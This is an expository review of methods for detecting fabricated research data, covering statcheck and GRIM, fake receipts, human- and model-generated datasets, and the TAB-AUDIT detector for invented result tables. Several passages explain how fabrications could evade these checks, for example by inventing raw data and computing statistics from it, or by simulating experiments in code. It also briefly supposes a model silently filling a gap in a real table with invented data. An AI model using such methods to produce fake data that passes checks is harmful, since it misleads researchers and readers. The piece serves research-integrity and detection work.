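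The program statcheck checks reported p-values automatically. It converts an article to plain text, extracts results in American Psychological Association format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*). It allows for rounding. For example, a paper might report t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, although a t-value of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055. The unrounded t-value could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0498 to .0613, so statcheck accepts the result. When a mismatch changes whether the result is significant, statcheck marks it as a gross inconsistency.

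Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 psychology articles and extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one that was grossly inconsistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%), which may reflect a bias towards significant findings. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found inconsistencies in 67 of 173 articles (39%).

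These figures include some errors by statcheck itself. In a sample of 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, the program flagged 56 results, but 11 of them were p-values legitimately adjusted for multiple tests. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) describes a similar problem with the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, which reduces the degrees of freedom and so raises the p-value. Researchers customarily report the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom, so statcheck flags a correct result as inconsistent. Overall, the program is still fairly accurate. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies that put its sensitivity above 83% and its specificity above 96%, so it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of correct results.

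A more serious weakness is that statcheck cannot read many results. It skips most tables and any result with an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. In the hand-checked sample, it found 67.5% of the results. *statcheck is flawed by design* (2024) argues that it misses the majority of results in the wider literature, and that many articles pass with no flags only because the program did not recognise their statistics.

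### What an inconsistency proves

An inconsistency shows that something in the report is wrong, unless the checker has misread it, but it rarely shows what caused the error. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03. The reported p-value is correct, but statcheck still marks a gross inconsistency.

A paper full of impossible results can have an innocent explanation. The study of experimental philosophy found an article in which all 15 chi-square tests were inconsistent. One test reported a chi-square of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .002, but the correct p-value for those figures is almost exactly 1. The researchers suspected, among other possibilities, that the article reported the wrong degrees of freedom. That seems likely, since a chi-square of 9.8 with one degree of freedom does give .002. The article may have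 reported the sample size as the degrees of freedom in all 15 tests.

Crone and Green say that GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE were not designed specifically to detect fabrication, and that an impossible mean probably reflects carelessness. The error rates in human papers support this. Suppose 2% of articles contain fabricated results, and statcheck flags all of these and half of the honest articles. Only about 4% of the flagged articles would then contain fabricated results. Once an article is flagged, raw data help much more than further arithmetic, because an honest author can usually find the slip and correct it.

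### Arithmetic errors in generated receipts

Shop receipts are a good test of arithmetic checks because the prices must add up to the subtotal and the tax must match the stated rate. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,235 images of receipts for *GPT4o-Receipt*, 935 generated and 300 genuine. For each fake, GPT-4o wrote the text of a receipt with 8 to 10 items and tax at 8.25%, and a separate OpenAI image model turned it into a realistic photograph.

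The researchers then asked five models to rate each image's realism from 1 to 5, check its arithmetic, look for factual problems such as implausible addresses, and decide whether it was generated. Thirty human annotators rated only the images' appearance, and Zhang and colleagues counted an average rating of 3 or lower as a verdict of "generated". The table includes the F1 score, a kind of average of the detection rate and the positive predictive value that is high only when both are high. The last column gives the share of generated receipts for which each model reported that the prices did not add up.

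| Evaluator | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | Reported sum errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 | 85.9% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 | 96.0% |
| Human annotators | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 | 63.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 | 10.4% |

F1 overstates how well some of these detectors work because three quarters of the images were fake. Flagging every receipt would give an F1 of 0.862, which is better than the annotators and nearly as good as Grok 4. If 1% of the receipts in an expenses system were fake, about 12% of Claude Sonnet 4's flags would be correct, compared with about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, even though Claude has the higher F1.

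People noticed the visual flaws more than any model did. On average, annotators rated genuine receipts 1.87 points more realistic than generated ones, compared with 1.38 for Claude and 1.24 for Gemini. Zhang and colleagues attribute the annotators' weaker classification to the arithmetic errors, since a wrong subtotal looks the same as a right one. However, nobody asked the annotators to add up the prices or to say whether a receipt was fake, and they spent a median of 14 seconds on each image. The result also depends on the cut-off, since counting a rating of 4 as "generated" too would raise the annotators' F1 to 0.917, above Gemini's, but would also raise their false positive rate to 30.7%.

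Sum errors were the most common fault that the two best models reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the image stage, where the generator draws digits as visual patterns without calculating anything. The percentages are weaker evidence of how common these errors are than they appear, because they are based on the models' own judgements. Zhang and colleagues say that these judgements match real errors in the receipts, but acknowledge that they have no independent verification of the arithmetic. They give no comparable error rates for the genuine receipts. A model that has already classified an image as fake may also be more likely to report a wrong sum.

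The models also relied on evidence other than arithmetic. To simulate a forger who corrects the sums, the researchers counted a model's verdict of "generated" only if the model had also rated the image 2 or lower for realism or found a factual problem. Claude's F1 fell only to 0.918 and Gemini's to 0.840. The true drop might be larger, since the models had seen the faulty sums when they judged realism and looked for factual problems.

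### Correct arithmetic from invented data

The receipt generator failed because it wrote totals without adding up the prices. A language model that writes a mean, a standard deviation and a p-value directly into a paper could fail in the same way, because nothing forces those numbers to be consistent. How often this happens is unknown, as no published study appears to have run GRIM or statcheck on results that a language model wrote. Huang and colleagues, whose detector looks for a different kind of incoherence in fake result tables, note that the designers of these tools did not have wholly generated papers in mind.

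A model can pass these checks by inventing the raw data first and calculating the statistics from it. Suppose it makes up 28 answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and then runs code to analyse them. The code divides a whole-number total by 28, so the mean passes GRIM. The standard deviation comes from the same whole numbers and passes GRIMMER. SPRITE can find at least one dataset that fits, namely the invented one. If the code also computes the p-value and the model copies it correctly, statcheck will not flag it. The checks confirm that the calculations are correct, but they cannot distinguish the invented data from real data.

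Making such a dataset takes little effort. In the case study *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability*, researchers used ChatGPT to produce material for a health science master's thesis and needed only a few extra prompts to generate a quantitative dataset. They judged it internally consistent enough to serve as an example dataset, although several variables had unrealistic distributions. A forger can also run the public checking tools on a draft and correct whatever they flag.

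Misattributed numbers can also pass these checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that GRIM and statcheck test only whether numbers are consistent with each other, so catching a misattributed number may require tracing it to the file it came from.

Individual patient records give investigators more to check than summary statistics do. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patient data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them. But it also warns that fabricated patient records can be plausible enough to escape automated checks.

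## Relationships between variables in whole datasets

Raw data usually come as a table with a row for each person or sample and a column for each variable. A forger can make every column look right on its own and still get the relationships between columns wrong. Investigators can test those relationships even when every calculation in a paper is correct.

### How columns constrain each other

Suppose someone takes a genuine table of 200 patients and shuffles each column separately. Every column keeps its mean, its outliers and its last digits, so it passes any test that looks at one column at a time. But the table now pairs one patient's age with another's blood pressure. The usual measure of what the shuffling destroyed is the correlation coefficient,

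r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / ((n − 1) × SDx × SDy),

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the two columns, SDx and SDy are their standard deviations and n is the number of rows. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one and close to 0 if the columns have no linear relationship. With 200 rows, two unrelated columns give a value between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of cases. If two measurements normally have a correlation of 0.5, its absence is easy to see.

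A table with k columns has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of columns, so 10 columns make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. A forger who adjusts one column to fix its correlation with another may spoil its correlations with the rest.

Some fields follow from others by a fixed rule. For example, a patient born on 14 March 1961 who first visits a clinic on 2 February 2023 is 61 on that day, but a forger who only subtracts the years will write 62. If birthdays and visits fall evenly over the year, this shortcut gives the wrong age for about half of the patients. Many clinics close at weekends, so their visit dates should all be weekdays. Two in seven randomly chosen dates fall on a Saturday or Sunday, and the chance that 20 such dates all miss the weekend is about 0.1%.

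The distribution of values in a column can also expose a fake. Lengths of hospital stay, for example, have a long tail of patients who remain for months, whereas a careless forger might produce a bell curve. Adding a few extreme values isn't enough, because related columns should reflect them. A patient who stays for 90 days should also have an unusual number of therapy sessions.

Honest records contain some of these oddities too, since clerks mistype birth dates and some operations can't wait until Monday.

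### Data that researchers fabricated

Hartgerink and colleagues tested their methods on both genuine and fabricated data, which makes their work a useful benchmark for data fabricated by humans. Their raw-data experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and respond more slowly if the word spells a different colour. The researchers paid 28 psychologists 100 euros each to fabricate a dataset, and offered another 100 to the three whose fakes were hardest to detect. Each psychologist made up the average reaction time and its standard deviation for 25 participants under two conditions. The genuine data came from 21 datasets in Many Labs 3, a large replication project.

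| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread of the participants' standard deviations | 1.00 |
| Size of the Stroop effect | 0.98 |
| Correlation between means and standard deviations (one value per condition) | 0.82 and 0.83 |
| Correlation between the means in the two conditions | 0.71 |
| Correlation between the standard deviations in the two conditions | 0.55 |
| Last digits (four tests) | 0.38 to 0.51 |

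The invented participants were too similar in how much their reaction times varied, and the invented effects were too large. Only three of the 28 fabricated effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. With so few datasets, one test's perfect score may be partly luck, and Hartgerink and colleagues don't expect it to hold in general. The scores for the correlations may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 21 genuine datasets both to establish what normal correlations look like and to check for false alarms.

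The best test could detect fabricated datasets only by how extreme their results were compared with those of genuine Stroop data. Its statistical model assumes that all participants are equally variable, which is not true of real people. As a result, every dataset had a p-value of 0.006 or less, and an investigator who applied the usual 5% threshold would have flagged all 21 genuine datasets.

Published summary statistics gave the tests less information. In another experiment, 39 researchers fabricated means and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Genuine results came from 36 laboratories. The fabricated effects were again too large, with a median correlation of 0.89 against 0.66, but this time effect size had an AUROC of only about 0.74. The best test of the standard deviations reached 0.83.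 At a 1% threshold, it flagged 9 of the 39 fabricated sets and none of the genuine ones. When the investigators treated all the standard deviations as coming from one population, although some described distances and others numbers of births, the test flagged all 39 fabricated sets and all 36 genuine ones.

In the anchoring experiment, exaggerated effects were harder to spot when forgers had used random number generators. In the Stroop experiment, where 19 of the 28 forgers used one, doing so made no consistent difference. A generator supplies random variation, but the forger still has to choose how large the effect is and how much people differ.

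Hartgerink and colleagues argue against running such tests automatically on the whole literature, partly because fakes are so rare there that even a good test would produce mostly false alarms.

### Classifiers trained on computer-made fakes

A classifier can learn the differences between real and fake data from labelled examples, so nobody has to decide in advance which relationship to test. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, Bradshaw and Payne tried this on 100 genuine tumour samples, each with copy numbers for 17,156 genes. A copy number records whether a tumour has gained or lost copies of a gene. Tumours often gain or lose a whole stretch of chromosome, so neighbouring genes tend to change together. In the genuine data, the correlation was 1.0 between two adjacent genes and 0.27 between two genes farther apart.

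Of the three kinds of fake, only imputation kept these relationships. Random numbers and redrawn real values both lost them, because each gene's value was drawn separately. The researchers trained five types of classifier on 50 genuine and 25 fake samples, then tested them on another 50 genuine and 25 fake samples. They repeated this 50 times. The table shows the range of average accuracy across the five classifiers when given either the copy numbers or only the frequencies of the digits in the first two decimal places.

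| Kind of fake | Accuracy from copy numbers | Accuracy from digit frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 72–98% | 97–100% |
| Redrawn real values | 58–74% | 85–99% |
| Imputed values | 66–100% | 96–100% |

A classifier that labeled every sample genuine would score 67%, so most of the classifiers learned little or nothing about the redrawn fakes from the copy numbers. This is surprising because the redrawn fakes had lost the correlations between genes, while the imputed fakes, which four of the five classifiers identified perfectly, had kept them. A classifier can use missing correlations only if it can detect that they are missing, and 75 training samples are very few for learning how 17,156 genes vary together.

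The digit frequencies may have worked better because they indirectly reflected the lost correlations. A tumour with the same copy number along a whole stretch of chromosome repeats the same digits many times, and the repeated digits differ between tumours. A redrawn sample mixes values from many tumours, so its digit frequencies should be close to the average. Bradshaw and Payne did find that digit frequencies varied less among the fakes than among genuine samples, but they did not test this explanation.

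The training and test fakes came from the same programs, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well the method would detect fakes from a generator not used in training, including a language model. Bradshaw and Payne also looked for data from papers retracted for fraud, but they could not run the test because files were missing, records were incomplete and formats were inconsistent.

### Two generations of fake eye trials

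In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 to produce a fake clinical trial that compared two kinds of corneal transplant. Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu checked the data, as Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature*. They found that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, and that expected correlations between eye measurements before and after surgery were missing.

Matthias Wjst, who later joined the ophthalmologists' follow-up study, examined the same dataset in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial.) Wjst also noticed the mismatched names, along with operations at weekends, a suspiciously large number of 17-year-olds and a vision score that took only five values. The dataset had no missing values, which Wjst considered impossible in a real trial.

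Wjst disagreed about the missing correlations and did not expect vision before the operation to predict vision afterwards very well. This is reasonable because a transplant replaces the damaged tissue that limited the patient's sight. Genuine data from similar operations could settle the question, but Wjst had none for comparison. Names and weekend dates are easier to judge because judging them requires less medical knowledge.

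For the follow-up, Taloni and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets in November 2024 for three fictional trials of eye treatments. They ran 304 tests and found 103 marks of fabrication (33.9%), or between eight and nine per dataset. These are the kinds they single out:

| Mark | Number |
|---|---|
| Patient's name does not match recorded sex | 12 |
| First visit at a weekend | 12 |
| Very weak correlation between study variables (r below 0.1) | 12 |
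| Wrongly calculated age | 9 |
| Repetitive last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shape | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

Most of these marks concern agreement between fields, or between the data and the calendar. Repetitive last digits account for only seven.

The researchers then made 12 more datasets, revised in light of these checks. They ran the same number of tests and found 14 marks (4.6%), and four datasets passed every test. The model could therefore produce data without most of the original flaws.

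Both percentages come from fake datasets, so they don't give a false positive rate. That rate matters most for the revised datasets. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of honest data, 304 tests would produce about 15 marks, and the researchers found 14. At the same rate, with about 25 independent tests per dataset, roughly 72% of honest trials would have at least one mark, compared with eight of the 12 revised fakes (67%). Some checks, such as the one for names and sexes, probably have a false positive rate far below 5%. A blinded comparison with genuine trials would show whether the remaining marks help distinguish fake data from real data.

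### Averages that match and correlations that don't

More recent models can closely match the averages of real patients and still get the relationships between variables wrong. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, studied openly synthetic data, which researchers might use to prepare an analysis before they get access to confidential records. They gave three models summary figures, such as means, ranges and percentages, for 12 variables from 1,000 real hospital records of patients with hip fractures. They provided no correlations, but instructed the models to make the variables fit together in a clinically plausible way. Each model produced one table of 1,000 patients.

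The researchers compared the correlations for all 36 pairs of the nine numerical variables. They also fitted a formula to each synthetic table to predict patients' independence in daily life when they left hospital, then tested it on the genuine patients. The last column shows the share of the variation in independence among genuine patients that the formula explained.

| Model | Average gap in means, in standard deviations | Average gap in correlations | Largest gap in a correlation | Variation explained |
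|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.164 | 0.090 | 0.411 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.713 | −8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.262 | 14.6% |

A formula fitted to genuine patients explained 26.2% of the variance. The negative value means the predictions were worse than giving every patient the average score. Gemini matched the supplied means almost exactly, but its correlations were no closer on average than GPT's. Correlations in two genuine samples of 1,000 patients would differ by roughly 0.04 by chance, and the models' average gaps are two to three times that.

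Checks of individual rows gave less consistent results. In GPT's table, 44 of the 1,000 records paired a fracture type with an operation unusual for it, a combination that did not occur in the genuine sample. In Claude's table, 24 patients had more rehabilitation than a generous daily limit would allow for their length of stay. Gemini's table passed both checks.

The genuine sample also had no missing values, because Momosaki and colleagues had excluded every incomplete record, almost half of those that otherwise qualified. This weakens Wjst's argument that a complete table is suspicious, which holds only if the researchers claim to have left the data as they collected them.

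These results come from a single table per model, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models. The researchers could measure the gaps only because they had the real patients' data. An investigator who has only a suspicious table would have to compare it with correlations from another hospital, where patients and treatment may legitimately differ.

### Populations with too little variety

Social surveys allow a broader comparison because researchers already know a lot about how the variables in them relate. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSDataBench, a benchmark that compares populations written by models with real ones. According to Xie and colleagues' summary of the work, it covers 15 models and seven data sources. Four of the sources follow the same people over time, including Understanding Society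 in Britain and the China Family Panel Studies. The other three, including the US Census, describe people at one point in time.

SSDataBench tests five kinds of pattern:

- the distribution of a single variable;
- the association between two variables;
- the prediction of an outcome from several variables together;
- the order and timing of life events, such as jobs, marriages and births;
- the association between those life histories and other characteristics.

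When the models received little information about the people they were simulating, they tended to reduce real variety to a few simplified types. According to *MetaPersona* (2026), which describes a different method for building synthetic populations, the benchmark found that models collapsed towards typical profiles, exaggerated associations and failed to reproduce complex life courses.

A loss of variety can by itself exaggerate associations. Suppose education explains 10% of the variation in income, a correlation of about 0.32. If a model keeps the average income at each level of education but halves the standard deviation of incomes within each level, education then explains about 31% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.55. In the Stroop experiment, human forgers similarly invented people who were too much alike and an effect that was too strong.

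The fake eye trials had the opposite fault, with correlations close to zero. To catch both these trials and a fake population of stereotypes, whose correlations are too strong, a detector has to compare each relationship with its normal strength in genuine data and treat a large gap in either direction as suspicious.

Xie and colleagues also report early evidence that training a model on social science data makes the populations it generates more realistic. Their benchmark measures realism across a whole population, and nobody has yet used its results to calculate a detection rate for individual fake surveys.

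### Single figures and long measurement records

In some fields, an equation describes how the variables are related. Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, used ChatGPT to imitate measurements of quantum electronic devices. One was a transmon, a superconducting circuit used as the basic unit of some quantum computers. Textbook physics describes an ideal transmon well. They obtained four plausible graphs that could all have come from the same device, about as much evidence as a paper on such a device typically shows.

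Tests of correlations would detect little in graphs like these, since the equations guarantee the expected relationships. A specialist may still notice the absence of complications that occur in real devices but not in a simple model, such as jumps to higher energy levels. Frolov and Kravchenko judged the graphs themselves and did not run a blind test in which other physicists tried to tell real graphs from synthetic ones, so their study has no detection rate.

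They also altered a small part of a genuine measurement, which made an ordinary result look like evidence of a major discovery. Most of the file was still real, so the change would be hard to detect statistically. In the studies above, researchers requested every fake, and nearly all were wholly invented datasets. If a model filled one gap in a genuine table of 1,000 patients with invented data that nobody requested, the correlations would barely change.

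Long records were much harder to fake. An experiment on one device can last for months and fill thousands of files, while a paper may show five to ten datasets. The files also record times, temperatures, magnetic fields and instrument settings, and each device has its own pattern of peaks and shifts that should reappear from one measurement to the next. ChatGPT could not hold that much data at once, and it lost track of earlier changes. A false result also becomes harder to maintain as the experiment continues, because every new measurement has to agree with it.

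Frolov and Kravchenko therefore recommend that researchers share much more of their original data, along with their code and details of how they prepared their samples. They consider this more promising than statistical tests or AI detectors, which a forger can learn to evade. Their evidence about long records comes from one product, mostly with version 5.4 of the model, and agents that can manage files over long tasks may do better. Someone with the time and knowledge must also check the shared files, but that person can test thousands of relationships, many of which never appear in the published graphs.

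## Fabricated result tables in scientific papers

Most readers of a paper see a table of results but never the raw data. In machine learning, the table usually has a row for each method and a column for its scores on each test. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues published TAB-AUDIT, the fullest test so far of whether statistics can distinguish genuine tables of this kind from ones that a language model invented. Its detector uses only a paper's tables, without access to code, logs or raw outputs.

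Fake papers are easy to obtain. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that all 13 models tested could help someone commit academic fraud or produce junk science.

TAB-AUDIT separates a table's skeleton (the title, headings and row labels) from its numbers. A model can copy a skeleton more easily than it can imitate measured numbers, so Huang and colleagues looked for tables with ordinary labels and unusual numbers.

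### Perplexity and the mismatch score

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A model that Huang and colleagues call the observer reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as when each token is chosen from four equally likely ones.

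TAB-AUDIT converts each table to text in three ways. The full version contains everything. The skeleton version has a placeholder instead of each number. The digit version contains only the numbers, with spaces between the characters, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4". If D is the perplexity of the digit version minus that of the skeleton version, then

mismatch score = sign(D) × log(1 + |D|).

The logarithm reduces the influence of very large differences. Consider a small table:

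| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.4 |
| Ours | 91.3 |

Suppose the observer gives these probabilities, which are made up for the example:

| Version | Tokens | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Model, Accuracy, Baseline, #, Ours, # | 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 4 |
| Digits | 8 3 . 4 9 1 . 3 | 1/8, 1/16, 1/2, 1/16, 1/8, 1/16, 1/2, 1/16 | 8 |

D is 4, so the mismatch score is log 5, or about 1.61. If other numbers under the same labels had a perplexity of 16, the score would rise to log 13, or about 2.56, and the table would look more suspicious.

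The digit version has no labels, so the observer scores the numbers alone. If the heading were "Error rate" instead of "Accuracy", the digits would still have a perplexity of 8, although an error rate of 91.3% for a new method would be absurd. The full version could reveal such a conflict. TAB-AUDIT uses the mismatch score and the logarithms of all three versions' perplexities as features.

### Patterns in the numbers

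Other features come from simple calculations on the numbers. Huang and colleagues give these averages for genuine tables and tables invented by GPT-4o:

| Feature | Genuine | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Strength of the trend down a column, from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| How nearly sorted the columns are, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
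| Number of decimal places | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Rows where one number is the percentage change between two others | 36% | 17% |

The invented tables repeat values more often, have smoother columns, show fewer arithmetic relations and vary less in their decimal places. Huang and colleagues attribute these differences to the lack of a real experiment, but some of them could result from table size alone. For example, a column of two different numbers always rises or falls. If the order is random, a column of three different numbers rises or falls throughout one time in three, and a column of four one time in 12.

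One of the GPT-4o tables that Huang and colleagues print compares two methods on two measures. With only two values, each column has to rise or fall. Each value also makes up at least a quarter of the entries, and no row has the three numbers needed for an arithmetic relation. The paper containing this table scored 0.9992 on the detector's 0-to-1 scale, but a genuine table of the same size would have the same properties.

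Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, ask readers to pick the genuine table from two sets of results for four methods, then reveal that both are invented. Both columns rise steadily from top to bottom in one table and neither does in the other, so a test for sorted columns would catch only one of the fakes. It would also flag genuine tables that list methods from weakest to strongest.

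Keita and Homan's exercise includes no genuine table, so it can't support their conclusion that nobody can recognise fabricated results by looking at a table. In Huang and colleagues' test, which did include genuine tables, three doctoral students had an AUROC of 0.66.

### Results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Huang and colleagues tested their detector on FabTab, a dataset they built from natural language processing papers, 1,012 written by humans and 976 fakes written by GPT-4o. The human papers all reported experiments and had appeared online within the month before collection, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

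The researchers used 1,490 papers to train the detector, 100 to set its threshold and 398 to test it. For each feature, the detector takes the median over all the tables in a paper. A classifier combines these medians into one score for the paper. The best classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The observer was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

To test the method on a held-out generator, Huang and colleagues also collected 197 fake papers by GPT-5.2 and 203 human papers on similar topics. They chose each threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%.

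| Detector | AUROC, GPT-4o | Detection rate, GPT-4o | AUROC, GPT-5.2 | Detection rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, random forest | 0.987 | 93.3% | 0.883 | 21.8% |
| All features, logistic regression | 0.986 | 85.6% | 0.825 | 6.1% |
| Perplexity features only, logistic regression | 0.884 | 37.4% | 0.855 | 17.3% |

The random forest detected 182 of 195 GPT-4o papers but only 43 of 197 GPT-5.2 papers. It wrongly flagged 5.4% of the human papers in both tests. At a conference where 2% of submissions were fake, about 26% of the classifier's flags would be correct if the fakes were like GPT-4o's, and about 8% if they were like GPT-5.2's.

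Binoculars, a detector of machine-written prose, had an AUROC of 0.683 on the GPT-4o tables. A version of DetectGPT, another prose detector, scored 0.397, which is worse than guessing. Methods designed for sentences evidently do not work well on tables.

### How AUROC can stay high when detection collapses

AUROC compares fakes with all genuine papers, but a strict threshold depends only on the genuine papers that look most suspicious. Suppose there are 100 fakes and 100 genuine papers. Twenty-two fakes score higher than every genuine paper, and each of the other 78 scores higher than 85 of the genuine ones. The AUROC is

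0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.85 = 0.883.

A threshold that flags only five genuine papers catches the 22 highest-scoring fakes. To catch the other 78, the investigator would have to lower the threshold until it also flagged 15 genuine papers. These figures match the GPT-5.2 result, although the actual scores could be distributed differently. The detector can tell most GPT-5.2 fakes from a typical genuine paper, but not from an unusual one.

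The same thing happens with prose. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had language models rewrite human-written text. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.990 for text that models wrote from scratch and 0.874 for the rewritten human text. At a false positive rate of 1%, its detection rate fell from 91.2% to 30.8%. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends reporting the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate and gives the example of a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written text at a false positive rate of 1%.

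TAB-AUDIT's threshold is also imprecise. Only 51 of the 100 papers used to set it were human-written, and 5% of 51 is between two and three papers, so a few unusual papers could move it a long way. In another experiment with the perplexity features, Huang and colleagues varied the observer and the model that wrote the training fakes. The thresholds were again meant to flag 5% of human papers, but the actual rates ranged from 4.3% to 17.0%. All of these rates are multiples of 1/47, which suggests the test included only 47 human papers.

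One detector in that experiment, with Llama 3 as the observer, caught 89.8% of the GPT-5.2 fakes but wrongly flagged 14.9% of the human papers. In the main test, the same combination of observer and training source caught 9.6% and wrongly flagged 4.0%. The two tests used different samples, but the contrast is consistent with many GPT-5.2 papers scoring just below a strict threshold.

### What the detector learned

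The mismatch score, which Huang and colleagues describe as their central signal, was the weakest feature set they tested. The next table shows results for the GPT-4o papers, using logistic regression as the classifier and GPT-2 as the observer for features that need one. The actual false positive rates were between 3.0% and 6.4%.

| Features | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 0.637 | 14.4% |
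| Perplexity of the skeleton | 0.850 | 18.5% |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.890 | 25.6% |
| Digit patterns and decimal places | 0.950 | 70.3% |
| Shape of the tables | 0.963 | 85.1% |
| All features | 0.986 | 85.6% |

With newer observers, the mismatch score's AUROC rose to 0.756 and 0.794, still below the AUROC of perplexity on either the skeleton or the digits alone. Shape features, which include the number of rows and columns, did nearly as well as the full set of features. A detector that ignored every number in the tables would therefore have caught most of the GPT-4o papers.

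Table size may also explain why perplexity separates the two groups. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured GPT-2's perplexity on sentences from good Wikipedia articles and found that short texts tended to have higher perplexities than long ones. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 36. Huang and colleagues subtract one perplexity from the other partly to cancel the effect of length. If table size affects both perplexities in the same direction, the subtraction would remove some of that effect, which could be why the mismatch score does worse than either perplexity alone.

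The kind of table may matter too. The generator's template called for tables of results, but papers by people also contain other kinds, such as Huang and colleagues' genuine example, which counts the examples and languages in a dataset. A detector can do well on FabTab partly by learning that such tables come from people, which would not help it with a human-written paper whose tables all report results. A fairer test would compare invented and genuine tables of the same kind and size.

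The GPT-5.2 results support this concern. Adding shape and number patterns to the perplexity features in a logistic regression classifier raised AUROC from 0.884 to 0.986 for GPT-4o but lowered it from 0.855 to 0.825 for GPT-5.2. The perplexity features alone transferred better, evidently because some of what the classifier learned from GPT-4o's tables was misleading for the newer model.

GPT-5.2 may also make fewer of GPT-4o's mistakes. Huang and colleagues reprint one of GPT-5.2's fake papers, about extracting information from English and Turkish clinical notes. One table lists the time each method takes to find its examples, the time it takes to rank them, and the total. All four totals are correct, and this kind of arithmetic relation was less common in GPT-4o's tables. In a table from another GPT-5.2 paper, all four averages are also correct, although every column of scores still rises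 steadily down the table. Two examples are too few to show how common either pattern is.

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading conference in the field, and it flagged 17. A false positive rate of 5% would have produced about 73 flags even if every paper was honest, so the actual rate for these papers must have been much lower. The experiment can't measure how many fakes the detector missed. Huang and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to examine a paper more closely, since unusual formatting or a badly extracted table can also raise its score.

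### Machine-written papers with real results

FabTab contains human-written papers with real results and machine-written papers with invented ones. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by recognising how a model lays out a table, even if it couldn't recognise fabrication. Such a detector could falsely flag an honest researcher who asked a model to format a table of results. Testing for this would require machine-written papers that report real experiments.

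Machine-written papers have other recognisable features. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) matched 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar problems. In 143 of the pairs, the AI paper came from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments. The study measured six features of the papers' reasoning and presentation, such as whether later sections repeat earlier ones and whether the text refers to a figure outside its own section. The combined score identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, but it does not indicate whether a paper's results are real.

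FabTab also covers only one field, and its main set of fakes comes from one model and one writing procedure. Medical papers have different tables, with patient characteristics, confidence intervals and p-values. Huang and colleagues did not test TAB-AUDIT on such papers or on tables fabricated by people.

### Simulated results and single fake tables

In FabTab, the models wrote the invented numbers directly into the papers. A forger could instead ask a model for a program that simulates an experiment, for example by giving each method a true accuracy, adding random variation for each test, and calculating the averages and improvements. The resulting table could have uneven gains and correct arithmetic, and the forger could choose its size and number of decimal places. Nobody has measured how well TAB-AUDIT would detect such tables, but several of its features would probably be much less useful.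 GRIM and statcheck would not help either if the program's calculations were correct.

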